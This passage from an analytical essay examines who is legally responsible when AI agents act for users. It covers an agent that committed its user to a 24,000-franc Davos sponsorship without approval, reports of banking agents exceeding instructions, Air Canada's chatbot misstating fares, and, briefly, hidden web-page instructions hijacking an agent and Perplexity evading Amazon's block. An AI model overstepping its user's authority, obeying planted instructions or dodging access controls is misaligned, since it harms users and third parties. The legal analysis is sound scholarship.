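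The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act leads to much the same result. The AI agent fits the definition of an electronic agent, and section 14 allows it to form a contract with a person. The rule on input errors would have protected the businessman if he had mistyped a figure while dealing with the software, but it doesn't protect Heyneman from his own program. The E-SIGN Act would prevent Heyneman from challenging the contract solely because software had made it, but only if some other rule attributed the software's action to him.

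The sponsorship purchase would likely be attributed to Heyneman, although he could argue under both the Act and the Model Law that he never used the software to buy a sponsorship. Article 7 of the Model Law appears to support this argument because it refers to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". But UNCITRAL recommends objectively identifying the person with the strongest link to the action, and does not require that person to have known about each step. Heyneman started the software and stood to gain a place at Davos. The provider had more control over how the software behaved but no interest in the sponsorship.

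If the country had adopted Article 8, he would have a better argument, but he would have to persuade the court that he could not reasonably have expected a commitment of this size. UNCITRAL's guide suggests that an action counts as unexpected if the user, knowing about it from the outset, would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. The commitment seems to meet that description, since he can't pay 24,000 francs, although the provider may have warned him that its product could make commitments.

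The harder requirement concerns the businessman. If he thought he was writing to Heyneman, he had little reason to suspect that Heyneman would be surprised. If he knew he was dealing with software in the middle of the night, and it accepted a large sum at once without asking any questions, he should perhaps have waited until morning. Openly identifying the software would therefore help the user as well as the person it writes to.

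The European Law Institute's rule would help Heyneman most if it applied, because the sponsorship was arguably far from what he could reasonably expect. But the rules cover consumers dealing with businesses, and Heyneman was probably acting for professional reasons when he sought a speaking slot at a gathering of business leaders. They would be more useful to a user whose AI agent had booked her a holiday for 24,000 francs.

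The wording of Heyneman's request matters most under the law for human agents. Explicit permission to sponsor something would have given a human assistant actual authority, though perhaps not at any price. Under the instrument rule, it would mainly weaken his claim of mistake. A private instruction to spend nothing would remove a human assistant's actual authority, but under either approach it would do little to help Heyneman against a businessman who had been given good reason to believe the promise was genuine.

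Telling the businessman that only Heyneman could approve payments would have been more effective. If every email had said so, a human assistant would have had no apparent authority to accept the sponsorship. The same emails from software would have been at most an invitation to wait for Heyneman's answer.

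## What courts have ruled about who acted

The most direct ruling so far on who acts when an AI agent does something for its user concerns access to computers, not contracts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concluded that when an AI agent shops on Amazon for a customer, it is the customer who enters Amazon's computers.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

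Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Like Google Chrome, it runs on the user's computer, and it includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

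Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) traces the dispute to a short line of text that browsers send to websites to identify themselves. Perplexity chose not to use a line that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it.

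Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, and a company can sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store, though she had earlier indicated that the case was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August.

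### The court's reasoning

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's browser, Safari, arguing that Apple does not visit a shop when Safari fills in a customer's address and payment details. It also argued that the software has no intention beyond the user's instructions. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates the store itself and, in Perplexity's own words, "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct it.

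The court first looked at which computers exchange data. It relied on a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, had filed jointly with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. When a customer visits Amazon, her browser requests the page from Amazon's servers and displays it on her computer. The Assistant reads the page there and may pass information about it to Perplexity, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

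The court then considered who could count as gaining access. The federal law punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. It said the Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so only the user or Perplexity could qualify. The Supreme Court has defined accessing a computer as entering it or part of it, such as a folder or database. Applying that definition, the court decided that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

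Calling the Assistant a tool resembles the instrument rule in contract law, but it doesn't settle whether the user or Perplexity was using the tool. The path of the data suggests it was the user, because her browser connects to Amazon, while Perplexity receives information from the browser and sends back directions. But the user doesn't carry out those directions herself. Software that Perplexity wrote does, so Amazon had a reasonable argument that Perplexity was doing more than giving advice.

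The court found further support in the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law against liability. The rule applies even in a civil suit, because the same words also define a crime. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, prosecutors might accuse its customers of conspiring with it or helping it, and the court doubted that Congress wanted to expose people to prosecution for shopping with a browser. This is a good reason to read a hacking law narrowly, but it is not evidence about who acted, so the same facts might lead to a different answer under a law without criminal penalties.

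The ruling seems less secure on the California law, which also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed. The court answered that the user is still the one who accesses Amazon, but more than one party can cause the same visit. The user causes it by asking for a kettle, and Perplexity arguably helps cause it by telling the Assistant where to click.

### What the court left open

Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under these two laws. It said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, which covers wrongs such as negligence, and whether, on a different record, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers.

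The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. For users, this may be the most important sentence in the opinion, because a user who is considered the one entering the store may also be the one breaking its rules. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in his comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, whether Amazon could now bring claims against users, perhaps even under the hacking laws. The court doubted that Congress meant to make users criminals on these facts, but Amazon would not have to prove a crime to claim breach of contract.

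### Power Ventures and the button in Cablevision

Kieran McCarthy, who wrote the main part of that post, had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort". He welcomed the appeal ruling because the judges took into account that the software acts on users' instructions. On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the ruling weakens website owners' ability to decide how powerful AI agents may enter their secure systems. It also complained that the judges had not deferred to the lower court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision.

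That decision was presumably *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), on which Amazon had relied. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks together. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting others and caused messages to go to their friends within Facebook. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable for continuing after Facebook told it by letter to stop, even though users had agreed to share the promotion. Perplexity also had its users' permission, and Amazon had told it to stop.

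Judge Smith writes that the cases differ in several respects, but he develops only one. He says the court in 2016 assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and discussed only whether it was allowed to, though he concedes that the earlier opinion implied that Power did access them. The law firm Cooley, in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), attributes the difference to the technology. Power's own systems sent messages directly on Facebook, while Perplexity's communications pass through the user's computer. This distinction is better than Smith's because it explains why the results should differ. But Smith doesn't draw it explicitly, so a later court could interpret the two cases differently.

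Goldman compares the ruling with the Cablevision case of 2008. Cablevision, a cable television company, let customers record programmes and stored the recordings on its own machines instead of in the customer's home. Film and television companies sued it for copying their work. A federal appeals court in New York held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. The court said that giving a command to a machine that obeys automatically is different from asking an employee, who then operates the machine to make the copy.

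Asking Comet for a kettle is, in a sense, also pressing a button, but it leaves more to the software. When a Cablevision customer pressed "record", the machine copied the programme she had picked, whereas Comet chooses which pages to open and which kettles to compare. An AI agent therefore falls between the machine and the employee in the court's distinction, because it does more than the recorder did but isn't an employee.

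Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG kept helping them, for instance by relaying their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer. Ticketmaster won. Goldman wonders whether, under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether Amazon should beat Perplexity on some other legal theory. He expects courts to examine exactly what each provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the one who acted once its help crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line". That would let courts reconcile these cases, but he warns that it would also lead to inconsistent results and high legal costs.

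He thinks both sides have good policy arguments. If websites can forbid visits by contract, people may get into legal trouble for ordinary browsing unless they check the terms of every site. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

### When the user's computer is off

Suppose a user asks Muse on Friday to watch the price of a coffee machine, then switches off her phone and laptop. Meta (2026) says Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. When Muse opens the shop's website on Saturday, the shop's servers exchange data with Meta's machine, and nothing passes through the user's computer. The arrangement therefore lacks the fact that counted most in Perplexity's favour and looks more like Cooley's description of Power Ventures.

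A court would still have to decide whether the user or Meta entered the shop's computers, or perhaps name both, because Muse is no more a person than the Assistant is. The Cablevision case supports naming the user, because the company owned the machines there too and customers could choose recordings in advance. The user asked for the price check just as those customers asked for a programme that would be on later. But each customer had chosen exactly which programme to copy, and the user has not chosen which pages Muse will open on Saturday.

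The court's remark about control could count against Meta. A separate program called the Sentinel runs alongside Muse, and Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. The Sentinel is there to protect the user and asks for her permission when needed, but a lawyer for the shop would probably present it as proof that Meta decides what goes in. A test that treats every safety check as control would put a careful provider at greater legal risk than one that let its software go anywhere. It would be fairer to ask whether the provider used its control for its own ends, for instance by sending Muse to collect prices that no user had asked about.

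Meta also plans a version in which only the user holds the key to her data. This could affect what Meta learns from a visit, but the visit would still come from a computer in Meta's cloud.

The location of the computer is a poor guide to who bought the coffee machine, though it may be a reasonable test for a law about breaking into computers. The user could make the same request to Comet and to Muse and get the same machine at the same price, so it would be strange if she were the buyer when she used Comet and Meta were the buyer when she used Muse.

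Amazon did not need a court to decide this before it acted. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse. It told users that an unauthorised AI agent's access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon was therefore using the option that the footnote had left open.

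Amazon's pop-up message relies on what the customer agreed to, while its public explanation puts more of the burden on Meta. A spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants and, in Amazon's view, should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Under this comparison, Meta is a business between the customer and the shop. Amazon can consistently say both, because a customer may break her agreement by sending someone who isn't welcome, but then Meta is a separate party and not just the provider of the customer's tool.

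On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin describes both the complaint and the block on Muse as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. The accusation could still affect the question of access if Amazon proves it, because the judges based their August ruling on their understanding of what Perplexity's servers did and expressly limited it to the record before them.

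### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its program had traded without anyone watching, though nobody doubted which companies were involved.

B2C2 used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had designed the software to offer ether, a digital currency, at a fallback price of ten bitcoins each if it had too little market data. In April 2017, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoins, a fault on Quoine's side left the exchange with very few offers. Quoine's software then began to close some customers' positions by buying ether for them at whatever price was available, and it bought from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

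Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 must have known. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the court looked at what the programmer, Boonen, had known. It reasoned that because the program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, its actions reflected what Boonen had in mind. The majority considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades happened. They found that he had not set the price knowing that someone would accept it by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement by cancelling them. One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

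The majority's test works because Boonen wrote the rule that set the price, and wrote it for the company that profited. An AI agent's programmers work for the provider and have usually never heard of the user or the deal. A judge also can't trace the agent's choice to a decision they made, because nobody wrote a rule that made it offer sponsorship money. If the Swiss businessman in the Davos case had also been using an AI agent, a court looking for a programmer who knew that Heyneman was making a mistake would probably have found nobody. The court could then hold both sides to almost any error, even one that would have been obvious to a human reading the emails.

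Mance's approach handles this better. A court can ask what an honest businessman would have thought of the exchange if he had read it, without finding out what anyone was thinking that night. But this treats a person as having known something he didn't, which may be harsh on someone with good reason to leave routine trades to a program.

### Businesses that answer for their own software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia reached its decision without considering the path of the data or what a programmer knew. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. When Moffatt applied, Air Canada refused to pay.

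Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Moffatt also had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

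The tribunal based its decision on Air Canada's control over the chatbot, since the company chose to put it on its own site and could have corrected it or taken it down. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot's answer was the airline's own statement in any deeper sense. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is hard to see what a better answer for Air Canada would have been.

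A German court also applied the test of business control in a 2026 ruling on Google's AI summaries, which appear above its search results. These summaries are a harder case than a chatbot that describes its owner's fares, because the material comes from other people's websites. A list of links directs readers to each website's own text, but a summary can combine two accurate pages into a false sentence that neither page's writer wrote. Those writers had no control over the new sentence, whereas Google designed the system that produced it and decided where to show it.

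For an integrated AI agent, the same test gives reasons to hold both the user and the company responsible. Air Canada owned the website, chose the software and gained from the ticket sales, but with a product like Muse, those roles are divided between the user and Meta. One of Meta's examples is getting a better price for a user's car. Suppose Muse tells a buyer that the car has never been in an accident, when the user has told it nothing about accidents. The buyer will hold the user responsible, much as Moffatt did the airline, because she owns the car and gains from the higher price. But Meta has far more control over whether the software makes things up. If Muse showed the user the message before sending it, she could have corrected it in a few seconds and would have much less reason to blame Meta.

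## Proposals for who should pay

If Muse invents a clean accident history for the user's car and the buyer pays too much, both the user and Meta may want to say that the software did it by itself. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) now bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system, including the user and Meta.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won with such a defence. Its example of an attempt was Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. Two business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, addresses this objection by allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability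 and the fault of others.

AB 316 therefore rules out one answer but leaves the others open. The car's buyer still has to show that the user or Meta did something wrong, and the user and Meta can still blame each other. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, took a similar position in September, saying that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). His statement was about businesses, so it is little help when a private user is selling her car.

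### What the new European rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers in the European Union to pay for some kinds of harm caused by defects in their products, however careful they were. Software is a product under the directive, even if it runs in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name is a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

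People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. A breach of privacy is not enough by itself, and neither is pure economic loss, which means losing money without any such injury or damage.

If an AI agent deletes a user's family photographs, she can claim the cost of restoring them, unless she can restore them free from a backup. If a defect makes the agent send a gardener to the wrong address, where he cuts down a neighbour's hedge, the neighbour can claim for the hedge. But if the agent pays too much for a car or promises to sponsor a conference, the user can't claim under the directive, because these are pure economic losses. The organisers at Davos couldn't claim under it either, since only human beings can.

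Within these limits, the directive suits AI agents quite well. A provider stays liable for defects that its own later updates introduce, and its terms of service can't exclude this liability. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes it too hard to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. An outsider's interference, such as exploiting a security hole, doesn't reduce what the provider owes, although the injured person's own carelessness can. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business. This exemption may cover OpenClaw, but not a commercial product built with it.

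The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Dots were on the market before December 2026, so a court may have to decide whether a later version is a new product. Countries must also pass their own laws to put the directive into effect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so.

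Another European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have been more useful to people who had lost only money. It covered fault-based claims and left each country to decide which losses count. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that one of the parliament's committees had called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

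*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

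The exploding charger is a poor argument for a second law, because the product directive already covers it. Losses like the one at Davos would be a better argument, because they arise when an agent signs something, which a charger can't do.

### Payments from a bank account or card

Other rules apply when an AI agent moves money out of an American bank account. Under the federal Regulation E, a customer who promptly reports an unauthorised electronic transfer usually loses at most $50. But a transfer counts as authorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it and hasn't told the bank that this person no longer has permission. If a customer lends her nephew her bank card to withdraw $100 and he takes $500, the bank doesn't have to refund her.

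Beliūnas (2026), who writes a financial technology newsletter, concludes in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that sharing a password with an AI agent also shifts the loss to the customer. This seems right when the agent merely overspends. Either the agent is the customer's tool and she made the transfer herself, or the provider made it after she shared her password. She has a better case against bearing the loss if the agent followed instructions that a thief hid on a web page, because she never gave the thief access to anything.

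Credit cards have a similar $50 limit under Regulation Z, but it applies only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who has stored her card in an AI agent has given shops some reason to believe the agent may buy things for her. The card company could therefore argue that even a purchase she had forbidden was authorised. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect such cases to test the limits of consumer protection law.

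Without waiting for the courts, JPMorgan Chase said in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the bank is also blocking outside agents from direct access to accounts. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) mentions an Axios story that some agents had exceeded customers' instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify it. California is now examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting such losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

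PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The bank therefore can't easily tell a customer whose agent didn't follow her instructions from one who regrets a purchase. This is a good reason not to make the bank pay for every mistake, but a weaker reason to leave the whole loss with the customer, because the provider may have a record of what she asked for.

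### Making the user pay

One proposal is to treat the AI agent as a tool and therefore hold its user liable. The user chose to use it, benefits from it, and can usually stop it. The user may also be easier for an injured person to find than a company abroad, though Shambaugh never learned who was running MJ Rathbun.

This is milder than the instrument rule in contract law, under which a user can be bound even by a malfunction that nobody foresaw. People don't usually have to pay for all the damage their tools cause. A gardener who breaks a window by swinging a hedge trimmer carelessly must pay for it, but he normally owes nothing if a blade flies off because of a hidden fault. So if the user was careful, the neighbour who lost his hedge would have to seek compensation from somebody else.

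One can work out what counts as careless from how courts treat people who use human helpers. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe two kinds of fault. Negligent selection means choosing a helper without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor one reasonably. A landlady who lets a shopping assistant write to her tenants may be negligent in selecting it. If she then ignores the tenants' complaints, she is also negligent in supervising it. The main objection is that supervision is hard when the user can't see or understand what the software is doing.

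A stricter proposal would make the user liable as an employer is for an employee's acts, even if she chose and supervised the AI agent well. The usual reason is that whoever benefits from delegated work should also bear the cost of its accidents. Gabison and Xian think this kind of liability may suit AI agents better as they become more autonomous, because they look less like products and more like services.

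An employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit, but software can't commit a wrong in the legal sense. A court could instead ask whether a human assistant who did the same thing would have been careless. A harder question is whether the employer is the user, who sets the task, or the provider, who controls how the software works. An employer can also add the cost of accidents to its prices, but a private user, such as a retired man whose AI agent ordered the wrong hedge cut down, cannot.

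### Making the provider pay

Gabison and Xian argue for holding providers liable on the economic principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Users may be unable to recognise a defect or do anything about it. A provider can protect every user by adding a spending limit once.

They object mainly that providers can't anticipate what people will do with their products, and so would face risks they can't estimate. They suggest that providers and users divide the risk by contract, after legislators and courts have clarified who is liable by default. This could work between two companies. It is less attractive for consumers, who don't get to negotiate the terms, and it doesn't help the neighbour with the hedge, who never agreed to the contract.

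It may also be hard to say when an AI agent that bargains is defective. One that checked with its user before every promise would be safe but nearly useless for getting a hotel to hold a room. But software that can promise 24,000 francs without asking looks defective by almost any standard, and the European directive still wouldn't cover the loss.

Legislators could extend the directive to bad bargains, though they have some reason to hesitate. When a user pays too much for a car, the seller gains what she loses, whereas the loss of a hedge benefits no one. A court would also have to decide what the car was worth before it could order the provider to make up the difference. Capping compensation, or covering only commitments above a certain size, might make this manageable.

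### Treating software as part of a company's mind

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis also uses the extended mind thesis, but to hold companies to account for their algorithms. Courts usually find out what a company knew or intended by asking what its employees did. If the company replaces those employees with algorithms, there may be nobody to ask. Diamantis proposes treating the algorithm as part of the company's mind, so that the company can't escape liability by automating the work.

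This is easier to accept for a company than for Otto. A company has no brain, so its "mind" has always consisted of whichever people and records count under the law. The proposal could also help in cases like the cryptocurrency trading case, where the judges had to rely on what a programmer had been thinking.

But the thesis leaves open which company or person an integrated AI agent belongs to. The same software might extend both the user's mind and the provider's. If it extends the user's, she could be liable for knowing things she has never heard of, which is much harsher than treating a bank as knowing about its own trading system. The proposal also helps only where liability depends on a state of mind. Even if the provider counted as knowing about the sponsorship on the night it happened, somebody would still have to show that it had done wrong.

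In the Davos case, the proposal might matter more when applied to the organisers. If they had used software that recorded Heyneman as looking for a free place, they would count as knowing this under the proposal, and he could more easily argue that they should have noticed the mistake.

### Sorting cases by the interaction log

Yao would let the answer vary with how the user and the AI agent were working together. A court would look at the particular step that did the harm, using the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, messages, actions and approvals. It would put that step into one of three groups:

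- **Tool use.** The user controls each step. The ordinary rules about defective products and missing warnings apply.
- **Joint planning.** Usually the user sets a goal and the AI agent chooses the means. Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for how he does the job. Sometimes the AI system advises and a person acts on the advice, like the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Liability then depends on whether the person had the means to check and used them.
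- **Autonomous drift.** The AI agent pursues a new goal that nobody gave it. The user owes nothing, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

The court would find the right group by asking whether the log shows a goal set by a person, and whether an ordinary chain of means and ends connects that goal to the harmful step. It would also ask whether the step was within the AI agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or has legal consequences, without confirmation.

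Even if Heyneman hadn't authorised the Davos sponsorship, it counts as joint planning because it was a way of getting him to Davos. The developer, or another company that supplied the agent, may be liable if there was no spending cap or request for approval. Heyneman could share the liability if he knowingly gave the software a general power to make contracts.

That result seems fair, but the comparison with contractors doesn't quite support it. If a roofer damages a neighbour's car, the client may not be liable because the roofer has to pay. The firm that sold the roofer his ladder normally doesn't. Software can't pay, so Yao would make the company that built it pay instead. This may well be good policy, but the support for it comes from the general reasons for provider liability, not from the comparison with contractors.

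Whether a case is joint planning or drift may also matter less than it seems, since the developer is most likely to pay in both. The main differences are what the claimant has to prove and whether the user shares the cost.

Another problem is that the provider often controls the log and has the most to lose from it. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence against whoever was supposed to keep them, as courts already do with other evidence. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme against real rulings, and that it doesn't help a victim if the liable party has no money.

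### Insurance and legal personhood

Compulsory insurance addresses that last problem. Drivers in many countries must carry insurance so that the person they hit gets paid even if the driver has no money, and a law could require the same for AI agents. Yao notes that insurers already sell AI liability cover to small businesses. Making each provider insure its product would probably be simpler than checking that millions of users are insured, but it would miss people who run free software at home. Some countries have funds for the victims of uninsured drivers, and the European directive allows something similar for people injured by defective products when nobody liable can pay.

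The usual objection to insurance is that people take less care when someone else will cover the loss (moral hazard). Yao suggests charging lower premiums for AI agents with good safeguards. That should help, but insurers would need claims data, and hardly any exists for products a few months old. Liability insurance also pays only when the insured person is liable, so it would have to be combined with one of the other rules for assigning liability. A fund that pays regardless of fault would avoid this, but legislators would still have to decide who pays into it.

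Finally, a legislature could make the AI agent itself a legal person, able to owe money as a company does. An injured person could then claim against the software without proving that any human was at fault, but the software has nothing to pay with. The California committee's analysis quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that legal personhood for AI could let the companies that profit from it avoid liability.

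A legislature could answer Duffy's objection by requiring the provider to give each AI agent a reserve fund, or by keeping the provider liable for any damages the agent cannot pay. A reserve fund would serve much the same purpose as insurance but with less money available, because an insurer can pool the premiums of many users. If the provider remains liable, it is unclear what making the agent a legal person adds.

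### Who would bear the Davos loss

To compare the proposals, suppose that the Davos organisers turned away another sponsor because of that night's messages and lost 24,000 francs. Suppose also that no contract binds Heyneman, since otherwise the organisers could claim the price from him. The nearly 4,000 euros he actually paid are harder to count as a loss, because he got to attend.

| Proposal | Who bears the 24,000 francs |
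|---|---|
| User liability as for a tool | Heyneman if he was careless to let the software negotiate alone, otherwise the organisers |
| Employer-style liability | Heyneman, however careful, if a human assistant's promise would have been a wrong |
| Provider liability for defects | The organisers under the European directive; the provider if the rule also covered companies and financial loss |
| Diamantis's extended corporate mind | The organisers, unless the provider did something wrong |
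| Yao's scheme | Mainly the provider; Heyneman shares if he knowingly gave the software a general power to contract |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, if the policy covers this kind of loss and somebody insured is liable |
| Legal personhood | The AI agent's own fund, and the organisers for whatever it can't cover |

In practice, the organisers might bear some of the loss under any of these rules. They would have turned away a paying sponsor because of a few emails sent overnight, and courts often reduce compensation for people who were careless themselves. American courts are also often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so several of the table's answers would require a change in the law.

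### Whether the answer depends on who acted

Provider liability and insurance work the same way whether the sponsorship was Heyneman's act, the software's or nobody's. So does AB 316. Even proof that an AI agent was the sole author of a harmful message would not be a defence under that California law.

Diamantis's argument depends most on a view about minds, since its main premise fails if the extended mind thesis is false. Even then, a legislature could adopt his rule as a useful fiction, just as it can treat a company as a person without believing that companies think. It could likewise make an AI agent a legal person without believing that the agent thinks.

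Employer-style liability is hard to reconcile with the claim that the user performed the act herself, because an employer pays for what somebody else did. But a court could compare the software's behaviour with a careful assistant's without deciding whether the software really acts. Yao's scheme doesn't depend on that question either, because it uses Bratman's conditions only to identify the relevant facts, such as control and authorisation.

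Those facts also bear on authorship, which is why it is easy to confuse who acted with who should pay. A user who has read and approved a promise has a strong claim to have made it, and it is also sensible to charge her for it. But the author of an action may not be the person who should pay for everything that results. If her AI agent follows her instructions exactly and a hidden defect in a payment system sends the money twice, the purchase is as much hers as any other, but she has no obvious reason to bear the cost of the second payment.

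## When the AI agent must check back

An AI agent checks back when it pauses and gets the user's decision before acting. If Heyneman's software had waited for him to wake up before accepting the sponsorship, there would have been no deal to dispute. But an agent that checked back about everything would save its user little work, so it needs a way to tell when to ask. One reason to ask is that it can prevent a loss greater than the trouble of asking. Another is that some decisions are the user's to make, even if a wrong guess would do her almost no harm.

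### Weighing the loss against the interruption

The idea of calculating when software should ask its user is much older than today's AI agents. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program from the late 1990s. LookOut was trained on about 1,000 messages to read the email a user had open and estimate how likely she was to want her calendar. Horvitz put a value on each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted, and the program chose the option with the highest expected value. It did nothing when that probability was low, asked when it was middling, and went ahead when it was high.

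LookOut's thresholds depended on the situation. An unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut needed more confidence before opening one. When the user was in a hurry, failing to help did more harm, so LookOut could act with less confidence.

For an AI agent that is about to take a particular step, this approach can be reduced to four quantities:

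- *p* is the chance that the user would object to the step.
- *q* is the chance that she would catch the problem if asked.
- *L* is the loss if the step goes ahead against her wishes.
- *c* is the cost of interrupting her.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of a problem and *L* is the resulting loss. If it asks, the user still misses the problem with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, plus *c* for the interruption. Asking is therefore better when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*.

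Suppose an interruption takes time and patience that the user values at $5. An agent is about to commit her to paying $31,000. There is a 2% chance that she would object, and if asked, she would catch the problem nine times out of ten. Asking saves 0.02 × 0.9 × $31,000, or $558 on average, so the agent should ask. Even if she caught the problem only once in a hundred times, asking would save $6.20 on average, which is still more than $5.

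Suppose a shop has run out of the user's usual coffee and the agent wants to substitute another brand for $12. Even with a 10% chance that she would object, asking saves only $1.08 on average (0.1 × 0.9 × $12), so the agent should buy the other brand without asking. But if the agent is substituting a $12 cake and the user has a nut allergy, the loss could be a night in hospital rather than $12.

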